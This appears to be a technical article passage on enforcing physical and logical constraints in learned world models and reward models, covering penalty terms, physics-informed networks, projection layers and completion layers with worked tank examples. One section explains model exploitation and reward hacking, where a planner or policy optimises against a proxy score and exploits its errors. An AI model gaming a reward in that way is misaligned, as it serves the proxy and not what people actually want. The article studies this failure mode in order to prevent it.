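# Enforcing known physical and logical constraints in learned world models and reward models

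## World models, reward models and known constraints

For many machine-learning tasks, people know something about the correct output before they collect any data. The total amount of water in a sealed pair of tanks stays constant, a company's books must balance, and the better of two essays is still better if a judge reads them in the other order. A constraint is a statement of this kind, which is true of the correct output whatever the data suggest. Ordinary training does not guarantee that a model will satisfy a constraint, because it fits the model to examples that are noisy and limited in number. The problem matters most for two kinds of learned model that other software uses to decide how to act: world models, which predict consequences, and reward models, which score them.

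### Predicting the next state

A world model predicts the next state of a system from its current state and, usually, a proposed action. In standard notation, it approximates P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each possible next state s′ given the state s and the action a. For a robot arm, the state might include the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of a cup. Using each predicted state as the next input produces a longer prediction, called a rollout. A planner can use rollouts to compare courses of action before acting, but errors in each predicted state carry forward into the next step.

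The true state is usually hidden. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a closed drawer that may or may not be latched. The camera image is the same in both cases, but the same pull has different results. Practical world models therefore compress a history of observations into an internal state and predict how that state changes. A physics engine, by contrast, advances a state it is given, and a policy outputs actions without needing to predict their effects.

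Usage is looser than this. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the same laboratory, acknowledges that the field has no consensus on what a world model is. It proposes reserving the term for systems that maintain an internal state, model how it changes and generate testable predictions. The state could describe things other than objects in a room, such as the molecular species and progress of a chemical reaction. More speculatively, a model of a small organisation could predict the effect of reassigning tasks.

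How well video generators learn physics is disputed. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that they capture regularities such as falling objects and flowing liquids but do not enforce physical laws. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (2026) tested eight generators on 40 tasks, checked 1,280 generated videos against measurable physical criteria, and found a best overall score of 57.76 out of 100. This is a composite score, not the percentage of videos that were correct, but it suggests that even the best generator has not learned a good deal of physics, or at least does not apply it reliably.

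### Scoring outcomes

A reward model takes an outcome, typically a question and a language model's answer, and returns a number. Developers usually fit it to comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard design, in which a language model processes the question and answer, and one added layer turns its internal representation of the text into a single score.

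The link between scores and comparisons is the Bradley–Terry model, which, as Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, note, came from the matching of players in games:

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the model to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the recorded comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because the probabilities depend only on differences, adding 100 to every score changes none of them, and a raw score of 7 has no meaning by itself. A reward model therefore has to be tested on comparisons it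 has not seen and on the behaviour it produces downstream.

The Bradley–Terry model, the most common reward model, already contains some constraints. Swapping a and b flips the sign of the difference between their scores, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. Because the model scores each answer separately, it cannot favour whichever came first. And because scores are points on a line, a model that ranks a above b and b above c must rank a above c. The first two constraints are largely uncontroversial, but consistent ranking is an assumption about human judgement that may not hold for the people whose preferences the model is supposed to capture. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists it among the model's assumptions, along with a single scalar reward and independence between comparisons, and reports that they often fail in practice. *What Does Preference Learning Recover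 from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) starts from the same problem and works out which patterns of preference the formula can represent.

Lambert also describes two kinds of reward model that don't come from comparisons. Outcome reward models learn from answers labeled correct or incorrect, and process reward models score each step of a chain of reasoning.

### Forms of constraint

*Informed Machine Learning* (2019), a survey of ways to combine prior knowledge with training data, classifies that knowledge by its form, such as algebraic equations, logic rules, differential equations and invariances. Four forms cover most of the rules that matter for world models and reward models.

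| Form | Requirement | Physical example | Non-physical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Two expressions have the same value | The mass in a sealed container stays constant | Debits equal credits |
| Inequality | A quantity stays on one side of a limit | Density is positive | Purchases stay within a spending limit |
| Symmetry | Transforming the input transforms the output to match, or leaves it alone | Rotating a scene about the vertical rotates the predicted motion | Swapping the order of presentation leaves the preference unchanged |
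| Logical rule | The truth of some statements limits the truth of others | If the latch holds, the drawer stays shut | Exactly one label in a set is true |

Equalities and inequalities restrict each output separately. For the linear case, *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules* (2025) defines the permitted outputs for an input x as all y that satisfy G(x)y = g(x) and H(x)y ≤ h(x). G and H are matrices of coefficients, g contains the required values, and h contains the upper limits. All four may vary with x, for example when customers have different spending limits.

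A symmetry relates a model's outputs for two different inputs. If R is a rotation and f is the model, the requirement is f(Rx) = R f(x), which is called equivariance. When the output should not change, as when R alters only the order of presentation, the requirement is f(Rx) = f(x), which is called invariance. A tester has to run the model at least twice to detect a broken symmetry.

Neural networks produce numbers between the true and false values that logical rules use. For example, a model that gives three labels the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfies the equation "the probabilities sum to 1" without picking exactly one label.

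Each of these rules holds only under stated conditions. *Physical AI* notes that a container exchanging liquid with its surroundings obeys a balance equation, in which the change in the amount inside equals inflow minus outflow. Requiring its mass to stay constant would be wrong, and strongly enforcing a wrong constraint biases the model.

A violation is the amount by which an output breaks a constraint. For an equality, it is the gap between the two sides. For an inequality, it is the overshoot past the limit, or zero if the output is within the limit. Training encourages a soft constraint through a penalty term in the loss (the quantity that training minimises) but does not guarantee it. A hard constraint holds for every output by construction, up to numerical error. *Projected Stochastic Momentum Methods for Nonlinear Equality-Constrained Optimization for Machine Learning* (2026) uses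 "hard" differently, for conditions that constrain the optimiser only during training, so the trained network may break them on new inputs.

### A sum that must equal 10

To see the differences, suppose a model predicts two quantities that must sum to 10. They could be the litres of water in two connected tanks that hold 10 litres between them, or two departments' shares of a budget of 10 million. One training data point is (6.5, 4.5).

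Those numbers add up to 11, so the data point violates the constraint by 1. If the constraint is right, at least one of the two measurements is wrong, but we can't tell which from the data point alone. A model that reproduces its training data perfectly will also reproduce the extra litre. The constraint alone doesn't determine the correct values either. It requires the second quantity to be 10 minus the first but doesn't restrict the first, so (6, 4), (6.5, 3.5) and (1, 9) all satisfy it.

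### Familiar and unfamiliar conditions

How well a model respects a rule depends heavily on the test conditions. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, distinguish three kinds of test. In-distribution tests use new cases from the same range of conditions as the training data. Combinatorial tests use new combinations of elements that all occurred in training. Out-of-distribution tests use values, such as speeds or sizes, outside the training range.

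The researchers trained video models on simulated balls and other simple shapes, gave each model the opening frames of a clip, and for the simplest motions compared the velocities in the generated video with the true ones. On a ball moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters and 3 million training videos had a velocity error of 0.012 within the training range, close to the 0.010 that comes from the measuring procedure alone. Outside the range the error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. For the combinatorial test they built scenes from four objects out of a possible eight, trained on 60 of the 70 possible sets and held back the other 10. The share of physically implausible videos on the held-back sets fell from 67 to 10 per cent as the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos. These results show that a claim that a model generalises is incomplete unless it specifies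 what the model generalises to. They don't show how the largest video models perform in 2026, because the models tested were small and trained from scratch.

The same distinctions apply to reward models. Suppose the correct answer is also the longer one in every training comparison. A model that has learned to prefer length will score perfectly on an in-distribution test, but it will fail when a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one, which is a new combination of familiar elements.

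### Consistency, accuracy and optimisation

Satisfying a constraint, predicting accurately and staying reliable under optimisation are separate properties, and a model can have one without the others. A constrained model is therefore not necessarily more accurate or safer, though people often describe it that way.

Suppose the true levels in the two-tank example are 6.2 and 3.8 litres. The prediction (2, 8) satisfies the constraint exactly but is wrong by 4.2 litres in each tank. The prediction (6.3, 3.8) is much closer, with an error of 0.1 litres in one tank, even though it violates the constraint by 0.1 litres. *Physical AI* therefore treats forecast quality and physical consistency as separate criteria, each with its own tests, and adds a third criterion, whether decisions made with the model turn out better in reality.

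That third question is harder because a planner picks the action with the best predicted outcome, not a random one. Suppose it must find which of 1,000 valve settings puts the most water in the first tank. The model is exactly right for 999 settings, none of which puts more than 8 litres in that tank. For the remaining setting, it predicts (10, 0) when the truth is (5, 5). Every prediction adds up to 10, no predicted amount is negative, and the average error is only 0.005 litres per tank. But the planner will always choose the faulty setting, because its predicted 10 litres is the highest amount for the first tank.

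*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* explains that planning optimises inside the learned model and so amounts to a search for the model's errors. This problem is usually called model exploitation. In reward models it is called reward hacking and has a similar cause, since the score is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective" for what people want. A constraint can help by excluding some of the errors a planner might find. In the tank example, a rule against negative volumes would exclude a prediction of (14, −4), which also sums to 10, but would still allow (10, 0).

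### Four views on using what is known

Researchers disagree about how to make a model follow a known rule. Some favour penalising violations during training, which they expect to reduce violations in almost any existing model with little engineering work. Others would build the rule into the model so that no output can break it, even on inputs unlike anything in the training data. A hybrid approach keeps the rule as explicit code, such as a physics simulator or an accounting routine, and trains a network only on what the code leaves out. Its proponents expect the learned part to need less data and the known part to stay open to inspection. Still others rely on data and scale, expecting a model trained on broad enough data to learn the rules along with the many regularities that nobody has managed to write down.

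These positions are more compatible than their advocates sometimes suggest. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that, for a fixed architecture and computing budget, the diversity of the training data limits how well a model can generalise, and the model's structure cannot raise that limit. Later it recommends imposing physical constraints selectively, where reliability matters most, partly because built-in structure improves generalisation outside the training distribution. The two claims are in tension, and which one holds in a given task depends on how much of the relevant range the data cover and whether the constraint is correct. Contrary data can still override an incorrect constraint if it is imposed through a penalty term, but not if it is built into the architecture.

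## Penalising violations during training

A penalty makes a known rule part of what training minimises. For each output, the training software measures the violation, squares it and adds it to the prediction error:

loss = prediction error + w₁ × (violation of rule 1)² + w₂ × (violation of rule 2)² + …

The weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each rule counts relative to the data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* gives a version for world models with terms for equations of motion, conserved quantities, and boundaries and contacts. A contact term could penalise predictions in which a robot's hand passes through a table. The terms can act on the predicted paths of objects or on the model's internal state, as well as its final output.

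Penalties work with almost any model trained by gradient descent, provided the violation is differentiable, meaning that the software can calculate how a small change in the output would affect the violation. A logical rule first has to be translated into numbers. In *Understanding and mitigating gradient pathologies in Physics-informed neural networks*, Wang, Teng and Perdikaris (2020) contrasted penalties with specialised architectures, which they described as limited to fairly simple symmetries and often laborious to implement. For many physical systems, such as fluid flows, the relevant invariances are poorly understood or hard to build in.

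Penalties can also use inputs for which nobody has the correct answer. If someone reads the gauges on the two connected tanks once a day, the prediction error can be computed only for those readings, but training can check that the predicted levels add up to 10 litres for every minute in between. Similarly, suppose a model reads two essays together and gives the probability that the one placed first is better. Swapping the essays should turn 0.7 into 0.3, and training can penalise any departure from this on pairs no human has judged.

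### The two tanks with a penalty

The gauges read 6.5 and 4.5 litres, and the true levels must sum to 10. With a penalty of weight w, training looks for the levels y₁ and y₂ that minimise

(y₁ − 6.5)² + (y₂ − 4.5)² + w(y₁ + y₂ − 10)²

The violation is v = y₁ + y₂ − 10. Setting the derivative with respect to each level to zero gives y₁ = 6.5 − wv and y₂ = 4.5 − wv. Adding the two equations gives 10 + v = 11 − 2wv, so v = 1/(1 + 2w).

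| Weight w | First tank | Second tank | Violation | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.167 | 4.167 | 0.333 | 3 |
| 10 | 6.024 | 4.024 | 0.048 | 21 |
| 100 | 6.002 | 4.002 | 0.005 | 201 |

The violation shrinks as the weight grows but never reaches zero. The levels approach (6, 4), the closest point to the readings that satisfies the constraint. At that point, each level is half a litre below its reading, because the loss treats both gauges as equally reliable. If only the first gauge was wrong, the true levels are 5.5 and 4.5, so the penalty makes the second level wrong and only partly corrects the first.

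A leftover violation can be correct when a rule is only approximately true. Suppose the tanks leak a little, so the total is only roughly 10. If the gauge errors and the total's deviation from 10 are normally distributed, with standard deviations σ and τ, then the most probable levels are the ones that minimise this loss with w = σ²/τ². When σ and τ are both half a litre, w is 1, and a sum of 10.33 is the best available estimate. This is the strongest argument for penalties when a rule is approximate. It also shows their limitation when a rule is exact, since τ is then zero and the right weight is infinite.

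A very large weight makes the loss harder to minimise. The loss climbs steeply when both levels rise together, because the total changes, and gently when water moves from one tank to the other, because the total stays the same. The condition number in the table is the ratio of the two curvatures, 1 + 2w, and a problem with a large condition number is called ill-conditioned. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the steep direction, so it progresses slowly in the gentle one. With the best fixed step size, the remaining error halves at every step when w is 1 but takes about 70 steps to halve when w is 100.

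The terms also compete, and at the minimum the data term still pulls the levels up towards the readings as strongly as the penalty pulls them down. In a neural network, all the predictions share the same parameters, so a term with much larger gradients can determine nearly every update.

### Physics-informed neural networks

Researchers have studied these difficulties most closely in physics-informed neural networks, which use a penalty to solve differential equations. *Critical Investigation of Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks* (2022) traces the idea to Dissanayake and Phan-Thien, who in the 1990s trained networks with an equation and its boundary conditions as soft constraints. Raissi and colleagues coined the current name after modern software made the necessary derivatives easy to compute.

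The convection equation is a simple example. It describes a pattern u that moves along a line at speed β without changing shape:

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

The network takes a position x and a time t and returns a value for u. Automatic differentiation, which training software already uses to compute gradients, gives the derivatives of u with respect to x and t, accurate to rounding error. Putting them into the left-hand side of the equation gives the residual, which is zero if the equation holds at that point. Training evaluates the residual at many chosen positions and times, called collocation points, and adds the average of its square to the loss. Further terms penalise departures from the known starting pattern and the boundary conditions.

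Suppose that β is 30 and the network currently represents sin(x − 20t), a wave travelling at the wrong speed. Its time derivative is −20 cos(x − 20t) and its space derivative is cos(x − 20t), so the residual is 10 cos(x − 20t). This residual reveals the error without any measurements of the wave. However, a network that returns zero everywhere has zero residual, and only the starting pattern, say u = sin x at time zero, rules it out. The equation penalty therefore works only if training also satisfies the initial and boundary conditions.

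A network of this kind usually solves one equation from one starting pattern, whereas a world model must predict from many states and under many actions. The evidence below therefore applies only indirectly to world models, though the loss has the same structure and the solutions are known well enough to measure errors precisely.

### Unbalanced gradients and failed convection

Wang and colleagues showed in 2020 how one loss term can overwhelm another. They trained a network with four hidden layers of 50 units on the two-dimensional Helmholtz equation, which describes steady waves. They chose an exact solution in advance, with one oscillation across the square in one direction and four in the other. After 40,000 steps of Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, the error was 18.1 per cent of the size of the true solution (15.7 per cent in the paper's running text). The gradients from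 the boundary term had clustered near zero and were much smaller than those from the residual, so the network came close to satisfying the equation but did not match the correct values at the edges.

According to their analysis, faster oscillations make this worse because differentiating sin(Cx) twice multiplies its amplitude by C². The loss squares the residual, so the bound they derived on the residual term's gradient grows with C⁴. The bound for the boundary term has no such factor, so doubling C allows an imbalance 16 times as large. They also measured curvatures of up to about 100,000 in the residual term, far above those in the boundary term. The tanks had the same problem at a large w, but here the equation itself causes it, even when both terms are weighted equally.

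Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, found that these networks can fail on the convection equation, one of the simplest partial differential equations. They trained a four-layer network with 50 units per layer on a problem that starts from a sine wave, trying a wide range of learning rates and averaging the results over at least ten random seeds. The relative error, which would be 1 for a network that returned zero everywhere, was 0.750 at a convection speed of 20, 0.897 at 30 and 0.961 at 40.

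Changing the penalty weight w altered the error but didn't fix it. A smaller weight made the loss smoother and easier to minimise, but the solutions did not satisfy the equation. A larger weight made the loss surface more complicated. Raising w in response to a large violation may therefore make the problem worse.

### How well the remedies work

Wang and colleagues addressed this by adjusting the weights during training. At intervals, their algorithm divides the largest gradient of the residual term by the average gradient of each of the other terms, and weights each of those terms by a running average of its ratio. On the Helmholtz problem this cut the error from 0.181 to 0.0127, and a modified architecture reduced it to 0.00369. The method adds little computation, and the user does not have to search for good weights. It balances the terms but does not force any of them to zero.

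A curriculum starts with an easy version of the rule and makes it harder in stages. Krishnapriyan and colleagues trained their network at a low convection speed, then reused its parameters as the starting point for a higher one. At a speed of 30 the error fell from 0.897 to 0.020, and at 40 from 0.961 to 0.053. The architecture had not changed, so the original failures could not have come from a network too small to represent the answer. They also tried solving for a short stretch of time, then using the result as the starting pattern for the next. On an equation that combines a chemical reaction with diffusion, this reduced one error from 0.935 to 0.024 with the same total number of collocation points. Both methods rely on features that not every rule has. For example, the rule that debits equal credits has no obvious easier version to start from.

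Augmented Lagrangian methods reduce the leftover violation while keeping w moderate. In the tank example, they add a term m(y₁ + y₂ − 10) to the loss, with m starting at zero. After each round of minimisation, they increase m by 2w times the remaining violation, so the correction grows for as long as the rule is broken. With w fixed at 1, the violation falls from 0.333 to 0.111 and then 0.037. After five rounds it is 0.004, slightly less than a plain penalty leaves at w = 100, and the condition number is still only 3.

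*Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022) favours constrained optimisation over a fixed penalty and reports errors several orders of magnitude lower than those of existing physics-informed networks on benchmark problems. In the tank example, the unknowns are the levels themselves, so the answer satisfies the rule once the method converges. But a network's unknowns are its parameters, and fitting them so that the rule holds at the training points doesn't ensure that it holds for a new input. Spotorno, Leal Filho and Fröhlich (2025) make this objection to augmented Lagrangian training in *Hard-Constrained Neural Networks with Physics-Embedded Architecture for Residual Dynamics Learning*. The finished model typically runs without the solver that enforces the constraint, so small violations can return and accumulate over a long rollout.

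The choice of optimiser also matters. Second-order methods estimate the curvature of the loss and take larger steps where it is low, which helps with ill-conditioned problems. The most common one for physics-informed networks is L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from its recent steps. Krishnapriyan and colleagues used L-BFGS in the experiments that failed, so it is not sufficient by itself.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *FP64 is All You Need* that those failures come largely from rounding. Deep-learning software normally stores numbers in single precision, where the gap between 1 and the next larger number is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. Useful updates can be smaller than that and be lost to rounding, and the optimiser's convergence test then ends the run. The researchers trained an ordinary physics-informed network with L-BFGS on the convection equation at a speed of 50, a harder case than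 any of those above. Its relative error was 0.690 in single precision and 0.0059 in double precision.

This challenges the common explanation that the optimiser gets trapped in a bad solution, separated from the good one by a region of high loss. When Xu and colleagues took a network that had failed in single precision and continued training it in double precision, the loss kept falling and the error then dropped steeply, so there had been no barrier to cross. They propose that successful runs also pass through a stage with a low loss but a wrong solution, and that failed runs stop there. Their explanation fits the convection results well, but it may not cover every case. In their table, the failed runs on two of the other three equations ended with losses of about 0.20 and 0.47, which are not close to zero.

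The same table helps check whether newer remedies work. Its figures are mean absolute errors relative to the true solution. PINNsFormer and PINNMamba are architectures designed for this problem, and PirateNet is another recent design.

| Method | Convection | Reaction | Wave | Allen–Cahn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, single precision | 0.690 | 0.979 | 0.275 | 0.972 |
| PINNsFormer | 0.033 | 0.015 | 0.349 | 0.991 |
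| PirateNet | 0.970 | 0.018 | 0.254 | 0.109 |
| PINNMamba | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.143 |
| Ordinary network, double precision | 0.006 | 0.027 | 0.008 | 0.016 |

Double precision gives the lowest error on three of the four equations, but all three newer architectures beat it on the reaction equation, despite the paper's claim that it outperforms them throughout. PINNsFormer and PirateNet each do well on some equations and fail badly on others. The comparison omits adaptive weights, curricula and augmented Lagrangian training, so it can't show whether those methods are still worthwhile once precision is adequate. The equations also have only one spatial dimension. Double precision would require a lot of compute for a large world model, since hardware and training have both moved towards lower precision.

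These results are evidence that penalties can be trained. They also show why a small training loss is weak evidence of a correct solution. The failed convection runs had an average loss of only 0.0133 but an error of 69 per cent. Even with better optimisation, a penalty does not guarantee that the constraint will hold. Spotorno and colleagues consider this the more serious flaw in safety-critical uses, but they still suggest a penalty or augmented Lagrangian training as a fallback when an exact correction has no well-defined answer.

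### Depth and keypoints in a video world model

Applying any of this to video is harder, because the laws of physics concern quantities that a video doesn't contain. A pixel has a colour but no mass or momentum, and its colour also depends on lighting, texture and camera position. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* therefore considers physical laws too restrictive when applied directly to pixels, and recommends constraining the internal variables that represent physical quantities. Simulating physics was a main contribution of only 17 per cent of the 200 works on world models that Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) classified in *From Generation to Simulation*.

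Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took an indirect approach in *RoboScape*. Their model predicts video of a robot from earlier frames and the robot's actions, and represents each frame as a grid of tokens (compact codes for patches of the image). They trained it on 50,000 video clips covering 147 manipulation tasks, and added two training objectives that they describe as physics-informed.

One task is to predict depth, the distance from the camera to whatever each part of the image shows. An existing depth-estimation model supplied the training targets. A separate branch of the network predicts the depth map and passes its internal features to the branch that predicts the image. These features should help the image branch keep the shapes of moving objects consistent.

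For the other task, an existing tracking model followed points through each clip, and the researchers kept the ones that moved most, which tend to lie on the robot and the objects it handles. A penalty with weight 0.01 pushes the predicted token at each tracked point to match that point's token in the first frame. If the robot drags a cloth, the patch of cloth under a tracked point should look the same after it moves. A further term weights errors along these tracks five times as heavily as errors elsewhere.

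Shang and colleagues trained versions without the tasks to see what each one contributed. In the table, higher scores are better for image quality and for response to actions, which measures how much the predicted video depends on the robot's commands. Lower scores are better for depth error.

| Version | Image quality | Depth error | Response to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tasks | 21.85 | 0.360 | 3.34 |
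| Keypoints only | 21.95 | 0.392 | 3.49 |
| Depth only | 21.71 | 0.342 | 2.95 |
| Neither | 21.49 | 0.357 | 1.99 |

The depth and keypoint tasks each help with their own goal, but adding keypoints makes the depth error worse, with or without the depth task. The full model has about the same depth error as the model with neither task, so the results only partly support Shang and colleagues' conclusion that both tasks contribute significantly. The effect of keypoints on depth error looks like the competition between terms seen in physics-informed networks, although the results don't show whether conflicting gradients are the cause.

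The clearest gain is in the response to actions, but its size is uncertain. The model with neither task has a value of 1.9871 on this measure, and a separate table gives the same value for Genie, an earlier world model. The two models differ on every other measure, so one of the entries may be a mistake.

The finished model seems useful. A robot policy trained on 200 generated examples of a simple lifting task succeeded 91 per cent of the time, against 92 per cent with 200 real examples. When the researchers used the model to evaluate policies at different stages of training, the resulting success rates had a correlation of 0.953 with those from a conventional simulator, although people had to judge by eye whether each generated attempt had succeeded. These tests used only the full model, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from the depth and keypoint tasks.

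Neither task enforces a constraint in the sense used so far. With the tanks or the convection equation, anyone can calculate the violation from the model's output alone. The depth task has no such rule and instead compares one prediction with another model's estimate, which may itself be wrong. A video could match the estimated depths closely while a cup gains speed for no reason. The keypoint task comes closer because it relies on a general rule that a point on an object keeps its appearance as it moves, but that rule is false whenever the object turns, passes into shadow or disappears behind something else. Both tasks are better described as auxiliary targets, extra things to predict that push the model towards useful internal representations. Shang and colleagues make much the same distinction in their survey of related work, grouping methods of this type with data-driven approaches rather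 than with predefined physical rules.

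## Building the constraint into the model

A model trained with a penalty can still break the rule on new inputs, which are often the ones that matter. A planner tries actions that are not in the training data, and a climate simulation may run for decades beyond it. Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues (2021) point out in *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* that a small conservation error in such a simulation could affect the planet's energy balance more than the greenhouse gases under study.

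People build constraints into the model to guarantee that they hold for every possible input. *Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) adds that using a penalty instead can change the solution, however carefully its weight is tuned, and can leave some problems with no solution. For example, if each unit spent over a limit adds 3 to a plan's score and the penalty subtracts 2, spending more always raises the score, so no plan is best.

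### Projecting onto a linear constraint

With projection, the network first makes an unconstrained prediction y. A final layer then moves it to the nearest point y′ that satisfies the constraint. Any set of linear equalities can be written as Ay′ = b. For the two tanks, A is the row (1 1) and b is 10.

The nearest point minimises ½‖y′ − y‖² subject to Ay′ = b. Introducing a multiplier λ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to y′ to zero gives y′ = y − Aᵀλ. Substituting this into Ay′ = b gives AAᵀλ = Ay − b, so

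y′ = y − Aᵀ(AAᵀ)⁻¹(Ay − b)

The inverse exists as long as the rows of A are linearly independent. For the prediction (6.5, 4.5), the violation Ay − b is 1 and AAᵀ is 2, so the layer subtracts half a litre from each level and returns (6, 4). The penalty approached this point as its weight grew, but the projection reaches it in one step, without ill-conditioning. It corrects any other prediction in one step too.

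Like the penalty, projection changes both levels even if only the first is wrong. If the true levels are 5.5 and 4.5, projection still reduces the straight-line distance between the predicted and true levels from 1 to 0.71. Pythagoras' theorem implies that projection can never increase this distance if the true levels satisfy the constraint.

This layer consists of matrix multiplication, which is easy to differentiate, so developers can train the model with the layer in place, and *HardNet++* (2026) argues that they should. If they add the projection only after training, they optimise an output that the model never delivers. When trained with the layer, the tank network has to learn only the difference between the levels, not the total.

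Inequalities take more work to enforce. Suppose the network predicts (12, 0), but the two levels must sum to 10 and neither may be negative. Projecting onto the sum constraint gives (11, −1). Raising the negative level to zero gives (11, 0), which breaks the sum constraint again. Repeating both steps gives (10.5, 0), then (10.25, 0), and the sequence approaches the correct answer, (10, 0).

Grontas and colleagues use a more elaborate procedure of this kind that works for any convex set of permitted outputs, meaning a set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. Equalities hold whenever the calculation stops, but inequalities hold only approximately after a finite number of rounds. For training, they compute the gradient by differentiating the condition that one more round would leave the final answer unchanged, which avoids differentiating every round.

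### Predicting some outputs and computing the rest

Completion is a simpler method, in which the network predicts some of the outputs and the constraint determines the others. In the tank example, the network might predict 6.5 litres in the first tank, and subtraction would give 3.5 litres in the second.

Beucler and colleagues used completion in a network that replaces a climate model's calculation of how rising and sinking air redistributes heat and water in a column of atmosphere. The network predicts 214 outputs directly, and four fixed layers then compute one more each so that the column conserves energy, water, and both solar and thermal radiation. The researchers trained the network on 42 million samples from one simulated year on an ocean-covered planet and tested it on the following year.

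| Model | Mean squared error | Mean squared violation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 290 | 28 |
| Network without constraints | 149 | 90 |
| Network with a penalty, 1% of the loss weight | 151 | 38 |
| Network with a penalty, 99% of the loss weight | 380 | 3 |
| Network with completion layers | 152 | about 10⁻⁹ |

The unconstrained network had about half the error of linear regression but violated the conservation laws more. With penalties, better conservation meant lower accuracy, and the heaviest penalty made the network less accurate than linear regression. The completion layers almost eliminated the violation and raised the error by only 2 per cent. This result is the best evidence here for building a constraint into the model, though it comes from one application with linear rules. Beucler and colleagues attribute the extra error partly to harder optimisation and consider it worth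 accepting, according to Stephens (2021) in *Teaching a Neural Network the Hard Way*.

Errors in the predicted outputs carry over to the outputs computed from the constraint. In the tanks, predicting half a litre too much in the first makes the second half a litre too low. Beucler and colleagues also found larger errors at whichever height in the atmosphere they computed from the constraint. Giving the computed outputs double weight in the loss reduced this bias but made the model slightly less accurate overall, while a weight of 20 raised the overall error to 240.

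They also compared their networks with ones that computed the remaining outputs only after training. Overall errors differed by less than 3 per cent, but the computed outputs were usually much less accurate when they were left out of training. In one pair of networks, the error in a computed humidity output was 44 when it was included in training and 240 when it was not.

### Constraining a probability distribution

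For the same two readings, projection splits the correction equally and completion puts all of it on the second tank. Which is better depends on how reliable each prediction is. Hansen, Maddix and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Physical Models that Can Respect Conservation Laws*, use a model that predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records the uncertainty of each output and how the errors vary together. They then correct both:

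μ′ = μ − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Aμ − b)

Σ′ = Σ − ΣAᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹AΣ

Suppose the two levels have independent errors with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.4 litres. The second variance is four times the first, so the second tank takes four-fifths of the correction and the result is (6.3, 3.7). Both standard deviations fall to 0.18, and the remaining errors are equal and opposite. Every sample from the corrected distribution therefore adds up to 10, and so does the mean. The formula for the mean becomes ordinary projection when the uncertainties are equal and independent, and completion when the first level has no uncertainty.

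Adding a small noise term inside the inverse lets the total deviate slightly, which suits an approximate rule such as the one for the leaking tanks. Hansen and colleagues prove that exactly enforcing a true constraint brings the mean closer to the true solution, with distance measured in units of the predicted uncertainty. They also report a fivefold improvement in mean squared error on harder equations. The correction relies on the model's uncertainty estimates. If the model underestimates its uncertainty about the first tank, most of the correction will go to the second.

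Hansen and colleagues apply the correction after training. *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) instead trains through a projection of the distribution and extends the method to nonlinear constraints. Its training objective is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to a forecast that matches the true distribution.

*SLP-ProbHard* (2026) contrasts projection with a second family of methods, which represent the outputs so that they cannot violate the constraints. For the tanks, a network could predict a share s between 0 and 1 and return 10s and 10(1 − s). The sum is always 10, neither level is negative, and no solver is needed. Similarly, a model of two temperatures, one of which must be higher, can predict the lower one and a non-negative gap. Finding such a representation is difficult when many rules interact.

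### Nonlinear rules and the cost of a solver

General nonlinear constraints have no projection formula. *HardNet++* replaces the constraint with a linear approximation near the current prediction, projects onto that, and repeats. Suppose a pendulum has a one-metre rod, so the weight's squared distance from the pivot must equal 1, and the network places the weight 1.2 metres away. The first step moves the weight to 1.017 metres and the second to 1.0001. The method converges this quickly because the constraint is smooth and the first guess was close. With several curved constraints, a step that satisfies one can violate another, so *HardNet++* has to relax the constraints it has already satisfied to make progress on the rest.

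Sometimes a change of variables makes a nonlinear constraint linear. Beucler and colleagues also built a network that predicts relative humidity, which makes the conservation laws nonlinear. They added layers that convert its predictions into quantities for which the laws are linear, and then applied completion as before.

Closed-form linear projection takes little computation, and when A is the same for every input, software can compute the inverse once. Projection that requires repeated solving takes more. In a test on a predator-prey model, *DAE-HardNet* (2025) found that the projection layer took more time than any other part of the system, and that its time grew roughly in proportion to the size of the problem. The paper suggests removing the layer after training, because by then it was moving outputs by only about 10⁻⁶. Removing it restores the original speed but also gives up the guarantee,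 so an unfamiliar input could produce a much larger violation that goes uncorrected.

*Learning Under Laws* (Singha, 2025) reports an overhead of only about 10 per cent for equations of fluid flow. The paper presents all its physical laws as guaranteed, but it uses a penalty to enforce the rule for shock waves, where pressure or density jumps abruptly. That rule is therefore no more guaranteed than the constraints enforced by penalties in the previous section.

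### Learning an energy function

Projection could also keep a predicted state at constant energy, but only if someone knows the formula for the energy. Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019), in *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, train a network to learn the formula. A Hamiltonian is a function H(q, p) that usually gives a system's total energy from its positions q and momenta p. Hamilton's equations turn it into motion:

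dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

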